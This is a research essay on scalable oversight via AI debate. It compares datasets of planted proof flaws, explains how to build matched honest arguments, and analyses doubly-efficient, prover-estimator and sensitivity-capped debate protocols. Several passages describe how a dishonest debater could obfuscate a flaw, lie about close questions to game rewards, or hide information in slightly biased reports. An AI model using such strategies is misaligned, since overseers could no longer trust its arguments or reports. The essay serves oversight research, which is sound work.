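*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is the collection closest in purpose, with five datasets for research on scalable oversight. One covers difficult science questions, with 191 correct solutions and 191 into which experts wrote an error. The best model tested found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. On a similar set of mathematical problems, the best model found it in 87%. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably find more.

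Models did much worse on the subset of arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. These flaws may be well hidden, but Recchia and colleagues note that the experts agreed so little that the task itself may be ambiguous. The arguments also reach the right conclusion, so they are not obfuscated arguments.

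Other collections have more carefully planted errors or more examples, but their arguments are too short. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers made 42 flawed pieces of reasoning and checked by hand that each contained exactly one intended error. The procedure is a good model, but the arguments are short enough for a reader to go through every step. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes about 260,000 faulty proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They average about 14 lines, and any debater with access to the checker would find the error at once.

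An experimenter could keep the checker as an answer key and give the debaters only an ordinary-language version of the proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes about 13,000 ordinary-language proofs whose error labels come from Lean. However, in a blind audit, 13 of 30 steps labeled as mathematical errors were judged sound. Lean had rejected most of these for formal reasons unrelated to the mathematics. An honest debater who correctly called such a step sound would lose points.

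In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors using an existing set of 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, with every step labeled. GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the faulty steps when they pooled its objections over repeated runs, so few of these errors are hidden. They also released a harder set of 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. These papers are closer to the length and difficulty a test needs, but only the errors their authors disclosed are labeled, so any other real error a debater found would be scored as a false alarm.

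*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts marked the first fatal error (one that breaks the whole argument) in each invalid proof, and separately marked slips that a small correction would fix. The distinction matters because the first mistake in an AI-written proof is often trivial.

Their results also show that a model can reject an argument without identifying what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation and the location of the error also had to agree with the experts'. It therefore rejected about 18% of the invalid proofs without giving an adequate reason. These cases resemble obfuscated arguments, but the model may just have raised a wrong objection. The problems also generally ask for proofs of true statements,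 so the model could not have known from other evidence that the conclusion was false.

None of these collections combines a wrong conclusion, hundreds of steps, a single flaw in a known place and a matched honest argument, so the dataset requested in AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* still seems to be missing.

### Making matched honest arguments

A test also needs matched honest arguments to catch protocols that reject correct arguments along with obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when small errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion.

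If the experimenter only replaces the false claim F in the logic tree with a true one, half of the "honest" trees will contain a false step. This is because the first split asserts A outright, and A is false half the time whether or not F is true. The experimenter can avoid this by using the pattern of the later splits from the start, asserting A ⇒ F and (A ⇒ F) ⇒ F. Exactly one leaf is then false if F is false, as before, and every leaf is true if F is true. The two trees have the same length and shape and differ only in the content of F.

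The factoring argument has an even simpler match. Replacing the number with a prime that has the same number of digits makes every interval claim true, and the rest of the text can stay the same. The judge must not be able to run a primality test, because that would settle the question without a debate.

The recipe works for both true and false answers, which helps when the arguments are in ordinary language. A writer who does not know which answer is correct can use it to argue for either, and is less likely to write the two kinds of argument in different styles. The experimenter then has to check every step of the arguments for correct answers, because the recipe requires subclaims that are only probably true.

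Planting an error in a correct argument leaves traces of editing, so the unedited original is a less suitable match than it seems. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* describes a set that pairs each of 720 correct solutions with four corrupted versions. One of the four edits deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the final answer back, which leaves a visible break before the answer. In *LeanTutor* (2025), the researchers created incorrect proofs by deleting one of the last three lines, so a debater who noticed this would only have to look at the end of each proof. *LeanPRM* had to discard proofs in which the text of the faulty step pointed out the error.

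The experimenter can reduce these cues in several ways:

- Choose the position of the flaw at random from all the steps.
- Make a harmless edit of the same kind in the honest version, such as replacing a step with an equivalent one.
- Have the same model rewrite both versions from beginning to end, then check that the flaw is still there and that no new ones have appeared.
- Never show a debater or judge both versions, since comparing them would reveal the flaw.

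Researchers can also start from a flawed argument and repair it. Kong and colleagues had models revise invalid proofs using the experts' corrections, and obtained about 1,200 proofs that strong models accepted as correct. They used these proofs to train a verifier, but the same method could produce honest counterparts to flawed arguments, written in the original author's style.

Whatever the method, the experimenter should test whether any cues remain. One way is to train a simple classifier to pick out the flawed arguments from features such as length, vocabulary and number of steps. If its accuracy is clearly above 50%, judges could use the same cues, and a protocol might seem to work because they had learned to recognize the editing.

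### Checking that the flaw is really hidden

Before running any debates, the experimenter should check that each argument meets the definition. The check uses a solver, a model with the same abilities, tools and computing budget as the honest debater. An argument passes if all of these hold:

- The solver rejects its conclusion, and accepts the conclusion of the matched honest argument.
- The solver locates the flaw no more often than blind searching would.
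- A much larger budget, or the answer key, confirms that the flaw is there.

Only parts of this method are published practice. Researchers already plant errors, check them by hand, keep clean versions for comparison, and score detecting an error separately from locating it. The requirement that the solver know the conclusion is wrong but do no better than chance at finding the flaw is inferred from Barnes and Christiano's definition, as are matching budgets and most of the precautions against cues.

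The success rate expected by chance depends on how many leaves the solver can check. In the tree with 32 leaves, a solver that can check three leaves and then guess will succeed 4 times out of 32, or 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a single guess. A 12.5% success rate would therefore be no evidence that the solver can locate the flaw better than chance. In practice, 32 short steps are far too few because a current model can check them all with little compute. The argument has to be large compared with what the honest debater can check.

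*FaithSieve* (2026) reports two measures that suit this check. Binary accuracy is how often a system correctly judges whether a proof is valid, and exact accuracy also requires it to name the first faulty step. For obfuscated arguments, binary accuracy should be high and exact accuracy close to chance. The experimenter should calculate exact accuracy on flawed arguments only, because the published version also counts accepted valid proofs as correct.

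The solver's prompt can greatly change the result. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model detected 31% of planted omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that used a taxonomy of errors. It raised false alarms on 20% of the clean arguments with either prompt. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it detected 90% but raised false alarms on half the clean arguments. An argument could therefore pass the check only because the solver's prompt was poor. The experimenter should try the best prompts available, including any that the honest debater will have, and count false alarms on the matched honest arguments.

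The answer key also needs to describe the flaw clearly. On the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the solutions' writers 79% of the time. If a model often disagrees with the key even when given the correct solution, a low score may mean only that the flaw has no clear location, and the experimenter would then mistake a vague answer key for a hidden flaw.

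The solver may also fail because it does not understand the faulty step, regardless of the argument's size. To rule this out, the experimenter can take the faulty step out of the argument, mix it with correct steps from the same argument, and ask the solver which one is wrong. If the solver still cannot tell, the step is too hard for the debaters, and a protocol that helped them search for the flaw would make no difference.

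## Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has to find one false step among too many to search. Two later protocols change that task. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater making an argument has to write it out in full, in steps a person could check, and the opponent reads all of it. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

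### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats a task as a program whose instructions are in ordinary language. In one example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students tells an AI system to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Some of these steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgment. The paper represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step.

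If the task takes T steps, its complete record, or transcript, has T entries. The simplest version of the protocol works like this:

1. One debater, the proposer, writes out the transcript.
2. The other, the challenger, names an entry that it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that entry. The challenger wins if it is wrong, and the proposer wins if it is right.

For a task that takes T steps of computation, an honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, including those spent predicting how people would answer every question of judgment. The judge consults human opinion a fixed number of times, however long the transcript is. The rest of the judge's work grows only with the length of a single question and the logarithm of T. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the debaters and the judge.

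An honest debater with this much computation wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. The 2018 result did not guarantee this for an honest debater with limited computation. The opponent's extra computation doesn't help here because every step is written out and the challenger has time to check them all.

The judge can skip most of the transcript only because the protocol allows cross-examination of separate copies of the debaters. Without cross-examination, the proposer states what the program's memory contains halfway through, the challenger picks the half with the error, and they keep halving until one step is left. In that version, the judge's work also grows with the amount of memory the program uses.

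The protocol also covers questions whose answers are hard to find but possible to check. If the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps, the proposer first writes its own plan and justifies each part. The two debaters then argue over a program that consists of checking the justifications and carrying out the plan.

### When people disagree about a step

People give different answers to questions like "Does this study have a clear flaw?" In the version of the protocol for uncertain judgments, the proposer therefore states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 75%. The debaters then generate a random number together to decide which answer goes into the transcript. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and the random number is the fractional part of their sum, so neither debater can control it. If the challenger objects to the 75%, human raters answer the question, and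 the proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

Small errors can add up, so a proposer who is off by one percentage point on every question may reach a very different conclusion even though no single estimate looks wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that the program is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every judgment changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K squared. Under this assumption, an honest proposer wins with a probability of at least 3/5 and a dishonest one with at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

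This saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 judgments, all of which must be yes. Then K is 100 and K squared is 10,000, so asking people all 100 questions would take less work.

The constants in the proof are also far too large for practical use. With the paper's constants, the judge would need about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, even if K were 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose the constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. An experimenter would have to choose a looser tolerance. For example, about 100 raters are usually enough to tell 75% from 60%.

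### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate excludes obfuscated arguments. In the RSA-2048 example, a person cannot check in one step that an interval contains no factor, so the dishonest debater would have to write out a division for every possible factor. That would take about 2^1024 divisions, which no debater can write out, so the dishonest debater cannot make the argument.

The rule also excludes many honest arguments. A model may have learned a reliable shortcut from a huge number of examples and apply it in one step, while a justification that a person could check would have to go through all the examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a debate about software, the debater who wrote the code would have to supply complete documentation of how and why each piece works, including answers to every plausible criticism.

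Recursion shortens a debate by expanding only the step in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that the debaters understand, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full transcript would have a million entries, while debaters who expand only the disputed step write about 2,000. But if the argument is obfuscated, the challenger again has to guess which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute. Applying doubly-efficient debate to the fully expanded tree would solve this, and the judge would need to consult human opinion only once. However, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes, the debaters' work would then grow with the size of the tree, which is usually infeasible.

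One possible fix is to let the challenger test whether the proposer can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, the challenger could multiply two primes of its own, give the product to a fresh copy of the proposer, and ask which interval contains a factor. A wrong answer is evidence that the proposer was bluffing about the original number. But the copy may notice that the number is a test and admit that it does not know. For some hard problems, nobody can produce a convincing new example together with its solution, so the challenger could not run this test.

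The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list obfuscated arguments among the topics for future work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) continues the research on efficient protocols but uses a single prover instead of two debaters.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate in 2025 and gave the two debaters different roles. The prover makes and defends an argument, while the estimator only assigns probabilities.

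1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. Later probabilities may depend on earlier answers, as in "if the first subclaim is true, the second is false."
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule combines the marks into an answer for the claim above.
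5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

The prover chooses where the debate continues and has to know where the estimator is wrong and in which direction, while the estimator never has to locate a flaw.

The rewards are zero-sum. In each round, let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim. If the prover says "too low", the prover receives the outcome minus p, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover says "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" earns nothing. At the last level, the outcome is the judge's decision. At the levels above, it is the result of the random draw, so the reward there depends on whether the estimator is consistent. For example, if an estimator rates a claim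 at 80% but its ratings of the subclaims imply only 30%, a prover who says "too high" gains 0.5 on average, before weighting.

Later rounds carry more weight. The reward at the last level has a weight of 1, and each level above it has the weight of the level below multiplied by r, a number less than 1. With d levels of splitting, the first split has a weight of r^d. The prover also receives a small initial reward of r^(d+1) if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. If both debaters are honest throughout, the prover earns only this initial reward.

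### A false claim with one false subclaim

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into two subclaims, both of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator knows from other evidence that the claim is false and rates it at 0%. It then rates the first subclaim at 50% and says the second is true exactly when the first is false. Each subclaim therefore has an overall probability of 50%, but the two are never true together, so the estimates are consistent with the 0% for the claim.

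The prover's expected reward is zero. The initial reward is zero because the estimator's 0% never agrees with the prover's false answer. The consistency check also gives zero on average. The prover can pick either subclaim and say "too low" or "too high", but it will be right half the time, gaining 0.5 when right and losing 0.5 when wrong. The estimator's probability for each subclaim is always 50 points from the truth, but the prover cannot exploit this because it cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

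The same reasoning applies to larger arguments. If one of 1,024 subclaims is false, the estimator gives each a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. The prover can pick one and say the estimate is too low. This is almost always correct but earns only 1/1,024 of a point each time. About once in 1,024 debates, the prover picks the false subclaim and loses nearly a full point, which cancels the gains.

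An implementation should carry the subclaim's overall probability into the next round, as the proofs do, but some versions of the written protocol carry the conditional probability instead. In the two-subclaim example, if the random draw marked the first subclaim as true, the conditional probability of the second would be 0%. The prover could then say "too low" and be right half the time, gaining a full point when right and losing nothing when wrong. This would give a dishonest prover a real advantage, and the experimenter might mistake the bookkeeping error for a flaw in the theory.

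### An honest argument with 100 necessary steps

Suppose an honest prover has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. If the estimator rates each step at 99% and treats the steps as independent, it can consistently rate the whole argument at about 37%, the product of the step estimates. That is 63 points too low, because the argument is correct. But the prover has to pick a single step, and the estimate for any one step is only one point too low.

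This is a problem because lying can cut the estimator's loss almost in half. With one level of splitting and r = 1/4, the initial reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. An honest estimator would rate everything at 100% and lose 0.0625 to the prover. The estimator who says 37% loses about 0.023 in initial rewards, nothing for consistency and 0.01 at the last step, for a total of about 0.033. The estimator can do even better by saying that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The argument's probability is then 0%, each step is still at 99%, and the prover gets only 0.01.

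By contrast, some arguments need only a majority of their evidence to hold up. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support a claim. To make the claim look certainly false, the estimator has to remove at least 15 of those 60 from the count. If it spreads the reduction evenly, it underrates each supporting study by 25 percentage points. The prover can pick any of them and earn 0.25, much more than the 0.0625 that the estimator was trying to avoid losing.

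Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of at most a small ε in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the claim above. In the majority-of-studies example, ρ is 4. With 100 necessary steps, all true, it is 100. Computer scientists already called this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and the successor protocol has the opponent check it directly.

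Some versions of the paper also include an older definition, (ε, ρ)-stability. It limits errors in the conditional probabilities and uses a ρ of 1/2, so errors must shrink at each level. The two definitions' values of ρ are not comparable.

The experimenter can protect the 100-step argument by setting r to 1/100. The estimator then loses far more by lying than it gains. However, the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls from 0.0625 to 0.0001, a reward that is hard to detect in an experiment and gives very little signal for training.

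Splitting the argument two steps at a time lowers ρ to 2 at each split, even when both steps are necessary. But an argument with 1,024 steps then needs ten levels, and the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. When every step is necessary, prover-estimator debate therefore gives about as weak a signal as checking one of the 1,024 steps at random. It does better on arguments that still hold after losing some of their support.

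### What the theorems require

The theorems concern yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with enough human judgments. The proof must split into at most q subclaims at each of d levels, and a person must be able to judge the final subclaims.

Completeness, the guarantee for correct answers, has two further assumptions:

- A single prover strategy correctly answers the main question and every subclaim in the tree. This may fail on at most a fraction γ of the questions.
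- The argument is stable with factor ρ. This too may fail on at most a fraction γ.

The honest prover's expected reward is then at least (1/ρ)^(d + 1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds against every estimator, including one with unlimited computation.

Soundness, the guarantee against wrong answers, requires neither assumption. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin. A prover who is always wrong therefore gets at most η on average.

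The estimator's computation is "comparable" to the prover's only in a loose sense. It grows with 1/η² and by a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims. The exponential factor arises because the estimator has to represent every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about 10^60 for 100, so the theorem treats q as a small constant.

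The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but gives no practical way to find it. Its procedure starts with an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability, then repeatedly searches for a way the prover could tell the estimates from the truth and corrects the estimates. A result from optimization theory limits the number of corrections, but each one requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain. Training would have to find a good estimator without those answers, and this proved difficult in a first trial with trained language models.

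Another theorem describes the outcome training should reach. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For questions n bits long, one version of the theorem requires that each of the two completeness assumptions fail on at most a fraction ε/4n of questions, and that training come within ε/2n of the equilibrium. The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly. With 1,000-bit questions and ε = 1%, accuracy would be above 96%, but each assumption could fail on at most one question in 400,000.

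Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded, because this reward falls below a known threshold if the prover cannot find stable arguments that it understands. The test works only if the estimator is close to its best reply, since a dishonest prover could also earn a high reward against a badly trained estimator.

### Needed for usefulness, not for safety

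Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasize that the protocol needs stability "only for usefulness, not safety." If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may go unrewarded for a correct answer, but a good estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from profiting. A developer who is unsure whether stability holds can therefore use the protocol, and the only risk is missing correct answers.

They qualify this for their method of making unstable arguments stable, which replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. They prove that with enough such evidence, a stable version of the argument exists. But the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If most of the 90 studies relied on the same faulty dataset, a majority could support a false claim, and the protocol would reward the prover for defending it. Safety then depends on the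 assumption that the evidence is independent, which someone has to establish by other means.

Barnes responded to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that summarizes the work. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look similar to obfuscated ones. Barnes wrote that, by this standard, the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

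This objection seems right about long arguments in which every step is necessary. Barnes wants a protocol to accept such an argument if the debaters can quickly tell which branch contains a mistake, as they might with a mathematical proof they understand well. In prover-estimator debate, the honest prover gets no credit for this ability. But a dishonest prover in the original recursive debate could win with an obfuscated argument, and removing the incentive to do so is progress even if some correct answers are lost.

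### An average guarantee against a known prover

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, co-written by Brown-Cohen, names two weaknesses in the guarantee. The first is that soundness holds only on average over a set of questions. If a prover happens to know the secret factors of one number in a thousand, the estimator can lose badly on that number without violating the theorem, as long as the prover's average gain stays within the margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suspected that some averaging was unavoidable, but the successor protocol gives a guarantee for each question.

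The other weakness is that the estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way. Under the theorem, every prover has an estimator that can limit its gains, but different provers may need different estimators. If an experimenter trains an estimator against one prover, freezes it and then brings in a new prover, the theorem does not predict the result. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. A fair test of soundness would fix the prover, train the estimator until it stops improving, and then measure how much the prover can gain.

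The theory also assumes that both debaters have the same abilities. When a reader asked why the prover could not hide a flaw from the estimator, Irving explained that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the argument fails if the prover is much stronger or very different. Another reader suggested that judges might be biased. If people consistently find cheerful claims more probable, the prover can exploit this when writing subclaims, and an estimator that predicts the judges' answers may be forced into inconsistency. Irving agreed that this was a serious issue. The theorem assumes the judge's answers are correct, so it does not protect against this bias.

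### What a test should vary

Both theories make predictions about the size of an argument, its stability and the debaters' relative computation.

| What varies | Prediction for doubly-efficient debate | Prediction for prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the argument | Accuracy and the number of human judgments stay level as the transcript grows, until it is too long for the debaters to write and check. | The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with each added level. The estimator's work rises steeply with the number of subclaims per level. |
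| Stability | If human answers are consistent, stability makes no difference. If they vary, the number of judgments needed rises with K squared. | Dishonest provers gain almost nothing at any level of stability. Honest provers have a guaranteed reward only if their arguments are within the chosen ρ. |
| Ratio of computation | An honest debater with enough computation to do the task wins, however much more the opponent has. | A dishonest prover's gains shrink as the estimator gets more computation. Extra computation does not help an estimator against an honest prover with a stable argument. |

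Size and stability tend to change together, because a longer chain of necessary steps is also less stable. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the subclaims the same and changing the rule that combines them. With 100 true subclaims, ρ is 100 if the conclusion needs all of them, 10 if it needs at least 91, and 2 if it needs at least 51. The honest prover should do much better under the last rule than under the first, although the judge and the estimator read the same text in both cases.

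The rule also changes how many subclaims must be false in a dishonest argument. One is enough if the conclusion needs all 100 to be true, but at least 50 must be false if it needs only 51 to be true. A wrong conclusion is hard to obfuscate under the second rule because checking a few subclaims will probably reveal a false one. A test of soundness should therefore let the dishonest prover use unstable arguments. If the experimenter allows only stable ones, the estimator may win without facing an obfuscated argument.

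The factoring arguments and logic trees are useful here because their honest versions meet one completeness assumption and fail the other. A prover who knows that a number is prime also knows that it has no factor in any of the 1,024 intervals, so the prover can answer every subclaim. But the argument is as unstable as possible, because a single exception would overturn its conclusion. In theory, a well-trained estimator should defeat the argument when the number is composite, but the honest prover has little guarantee of winning when the number is prime. A loss by the honest prover would therefore confirm a known limit of the protocol and would not be evidence against the soundness theorem. The experimenter should also run debates in which the honest prover chooses its own argument, because a short proof based on a primality test might succeed where the list of intervals fails.

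An experimenter can vary computation by giving one debater more reasoning time or more attempts while keeping the underlying model the same. For doubly-efficient debate, the most informative test is to give the extra computation to the dishonest debater, because the theory predicts that it will not help. For prover-estimator debate, the extra computation should go to the estimator. The theorem does not specify how much computation a language model would need in that role, so an estimator that loses at equal computation would not refute it. If a dishonest prover kept its advantage while the estimator's computation grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, either training failed to find the estimator that the theorem guarantees exists, or that estimator needs too much computation to be practical.

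## Debate that rejects arguments too sensitive to single errors

Prover-estimator debate depends on training to find an estimator whose probabilities a dishonest prover can barely exploit. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces these learned probabilities with a calculation. Each time an argument is split into subclaims, the opponent calculates how easily a few errors could overturn the conclusion. If they could do so too easily, the side making the argument loses immediately. If the argument passes this test, its conclusion can be false only if many subclaims are false, so an opponent who doesn't know where the flaws are still has a reasonable chance of picking one at random.

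### How a debate runs

The paper calls the two debaters Alice and Bob. Alice answers the main question and has to defend the answer. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion, a cap ρ on how sensitive the conclusion may be, and a number of levels d. Each level has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false.
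2. The debaters apply the rule to these answers. If the result differs from the answer Alice is defending, Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in Alice's answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on Alice's answer to it.

After d levels, the judge decides the one subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with Alice's answer to it.

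### Fractional block sensitivity

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Suppose a liar picks a sensitive block at random and answers exactly those subclaims wrongly. The conclusion is then always wrong, but any particular subclaim is wrong only some of the time. Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly the liar can spread the errors. If the liar can at best keep every subclaim's chance of being wrong to 1/50 or less, the sensitivity is 50.

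To calculate it, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B and solve a linear program:

- Maximize the sum of all the w_B.
- Every w_B must be at least 0.
- For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it must add up to at most 1.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity. Dividing each weight by this maximum gives the probabilities with which the liar should choose the blocks.

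This program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimum. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i:

- Minimize the sum of all the t_i.
- Every t_i must be at least 0.
- For each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it must add up to at least 1.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the sum of all weights. Since every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, Bob's pick falls inside any given sensitive block with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

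The quantity comes from research on how much of an input a program has to read. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) note in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals, up to a constant factor, an older measure called randomized certificate complexity. This measure is roughly the number of random checks a verifier needs to test an untrusted proof.

### Worked cases

**Two thirds of the papers agree.** Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support a claim, as in the majority example for prover-estimator debate. Overturning the majority takes at least 15 errors among the 60, so the dual gives each of those papers a weight of 1/15, and the total is again 4. Bob picks one of the 60 uniformly at random and has at least a 15 in 60 chance, or 1/4, of catching a lie.

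If 50 of 99 papers agree, one error among the 50 would overturn the majority. Each of those papers is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. With a cap of 4, Alice loses even if all the answers are correct.

In a conjunction of n steps, the conclusion needs every step, so each step is again a sensitive block by itself and the sensitivity is n.

The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. If Alice says that a conjunction of 100 steps fails because step 37 is false, that conclusion can change only if step 37 is true. The sensitivity is 1, and Bob always picks step 37.

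Bob should sometimes question some parts of an argument more often than others. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs the 60 supporting papers from the first case and the premise that these are the right papers to count. The dual gives the premise a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/15, for a total of 5. Dividing by the total, Bob questions the premise one time in five and each paper one time in 75. If he chose evenly among all 61, he would catch a false premise only one time in 61.

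For votes and conjunctions, symmetry makes these weights easy to find. They may be much harder to find for an irregular rule, because the dual has a condition for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10^29 possible subsets. But if Bob finds a solution to the first program with a total above ρ, the judge can check it easily. Bob never needs to list more blocks than there are subclaims, and the judge only has to confirm that each listed block reverses the conclusion and that the weights obey the limits.

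### Why a wrong answer loses at least once in ρ^d runs

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and the split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that Alice has answered wrongly. B cannot be empty, because the rule gives the correct conclusion whenever all the answers are correct. Reversing the answers in B would make every answer correct and change the conclusion from wrong to right, so B is a sensitive block.

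The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another wrong answer at the next level. The same argument applies at each of the d levels, so with probability at least 1/ρ^d, either Alice fails a check or the debate reaches the judge on a wrong answer.

With a cap of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64. To catch a wrong answer 95% of the time, the debaters have to repeat the debate 191 times, because (63/64)^191 is just under 5%. The judge decides at most one subclaim per run. If every split had 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would cover 99^3, or 970,299, final subclaims.

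If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss proves that the answer is wrong. But if the judge is wrong 1% of the time, she wins all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. She would lose about two runs on average, and a dishonest Alice at the theorem's limit would lose about five, so an experimenter would need more runs to tell the two apart reliably.

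### Long conjunctions

The logic trees with one false leaf split every claim in two, and both halves must be true for the claim to hold. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, so a cap of 2 allows the whole tree. Bob picks either half with equal probability, so in a tree with d levels he reaches the false leaf with probability 2^−d, the same as picking a leaf at random. At ten levels this is 1 in 1,024, and a 95% chance of detecting the false leaf takes 3,067 runs. Checking all 1,024 leaves would be less work for the judge. A cap below 2 would reject the tree, but it would also reject every honest argument that needs two steps to be true. These results come from the theorem, not from an experiment.

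The cap therefore gives little protection unless the number of levels is also limited. With a cap of 4, Alice could not present 1,024 necessary steps in one split, but she could split them in two at each of ten levels and pass every check. With three levels, she can fit at most 4^3, or 64, necessary steps into the tree. *Properties and Applications of Boolean Function Composition* (Tal) shows that most complexity measures of this kind multiply when one function is nested inside another. An experimenter should set and report ρ^d, the cap raised to the number of levels, and expect to need about three times that many runs for 95% detection.

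The guarantee for an honest Alice holds whatever Bob does, so Bob doesn't have to pick at random and can go straight to the false step if he can find it. On a two-way conjunction tree with a cap of 2, the protocol amounts to ordinary recursive debate in which an opponent who cannot find the flaw guesses.

### What it gains over prover-estimator debate

Chen, Li and Xun, three of the four people who developed the new protocol, had earlier found an error in the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They fixed it by correcting the definition of stability. The corrected stability factor is fractional block sensitivity, so both protocols cover the same class of problems.

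The new guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question, not only on average. Any wrong answer loses with probability at least 1 in ρ^d, even on a question that Alice has singled out.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* claims that dominant strategies are much easier to reach in training, but offers no experiment. Bob's strategy in the proof is a fixed calculation, which gives this protocol a practical advantage over prover-estimator debate. An experimenter can train a new dishonest Alice against the same Bob and still know what the theorem predicts.

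The claim about honesty applies to Alice only when the correct answer has an argument whose sensitivity is within the cap. Suppose the cap is 4 and 50 of 99 papers support an assumption. An honest Alice who says so always loses because her answer has a sensitivity of 50. A dishonest Alice can say that only 33 papers support it, lying about 17. Her answer passes because its sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. In a one-level debate, Bob catches the lie 17 times in 66, so Alice wins about 74% of the time.

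Training on single runs would therefore reward Alice for lying about close questions. If each question were run 11 times and Alice had to win every run, the lie would succeed less than 5% of the time, but honesty would still never win. One remedy would be to let Alice decline to answer, for a higher reward than she could expect from lying.

Even when honesty wins, the guarantee covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater in doubly-efficient debate can win while using small biases in its reports to convey unrelated information.

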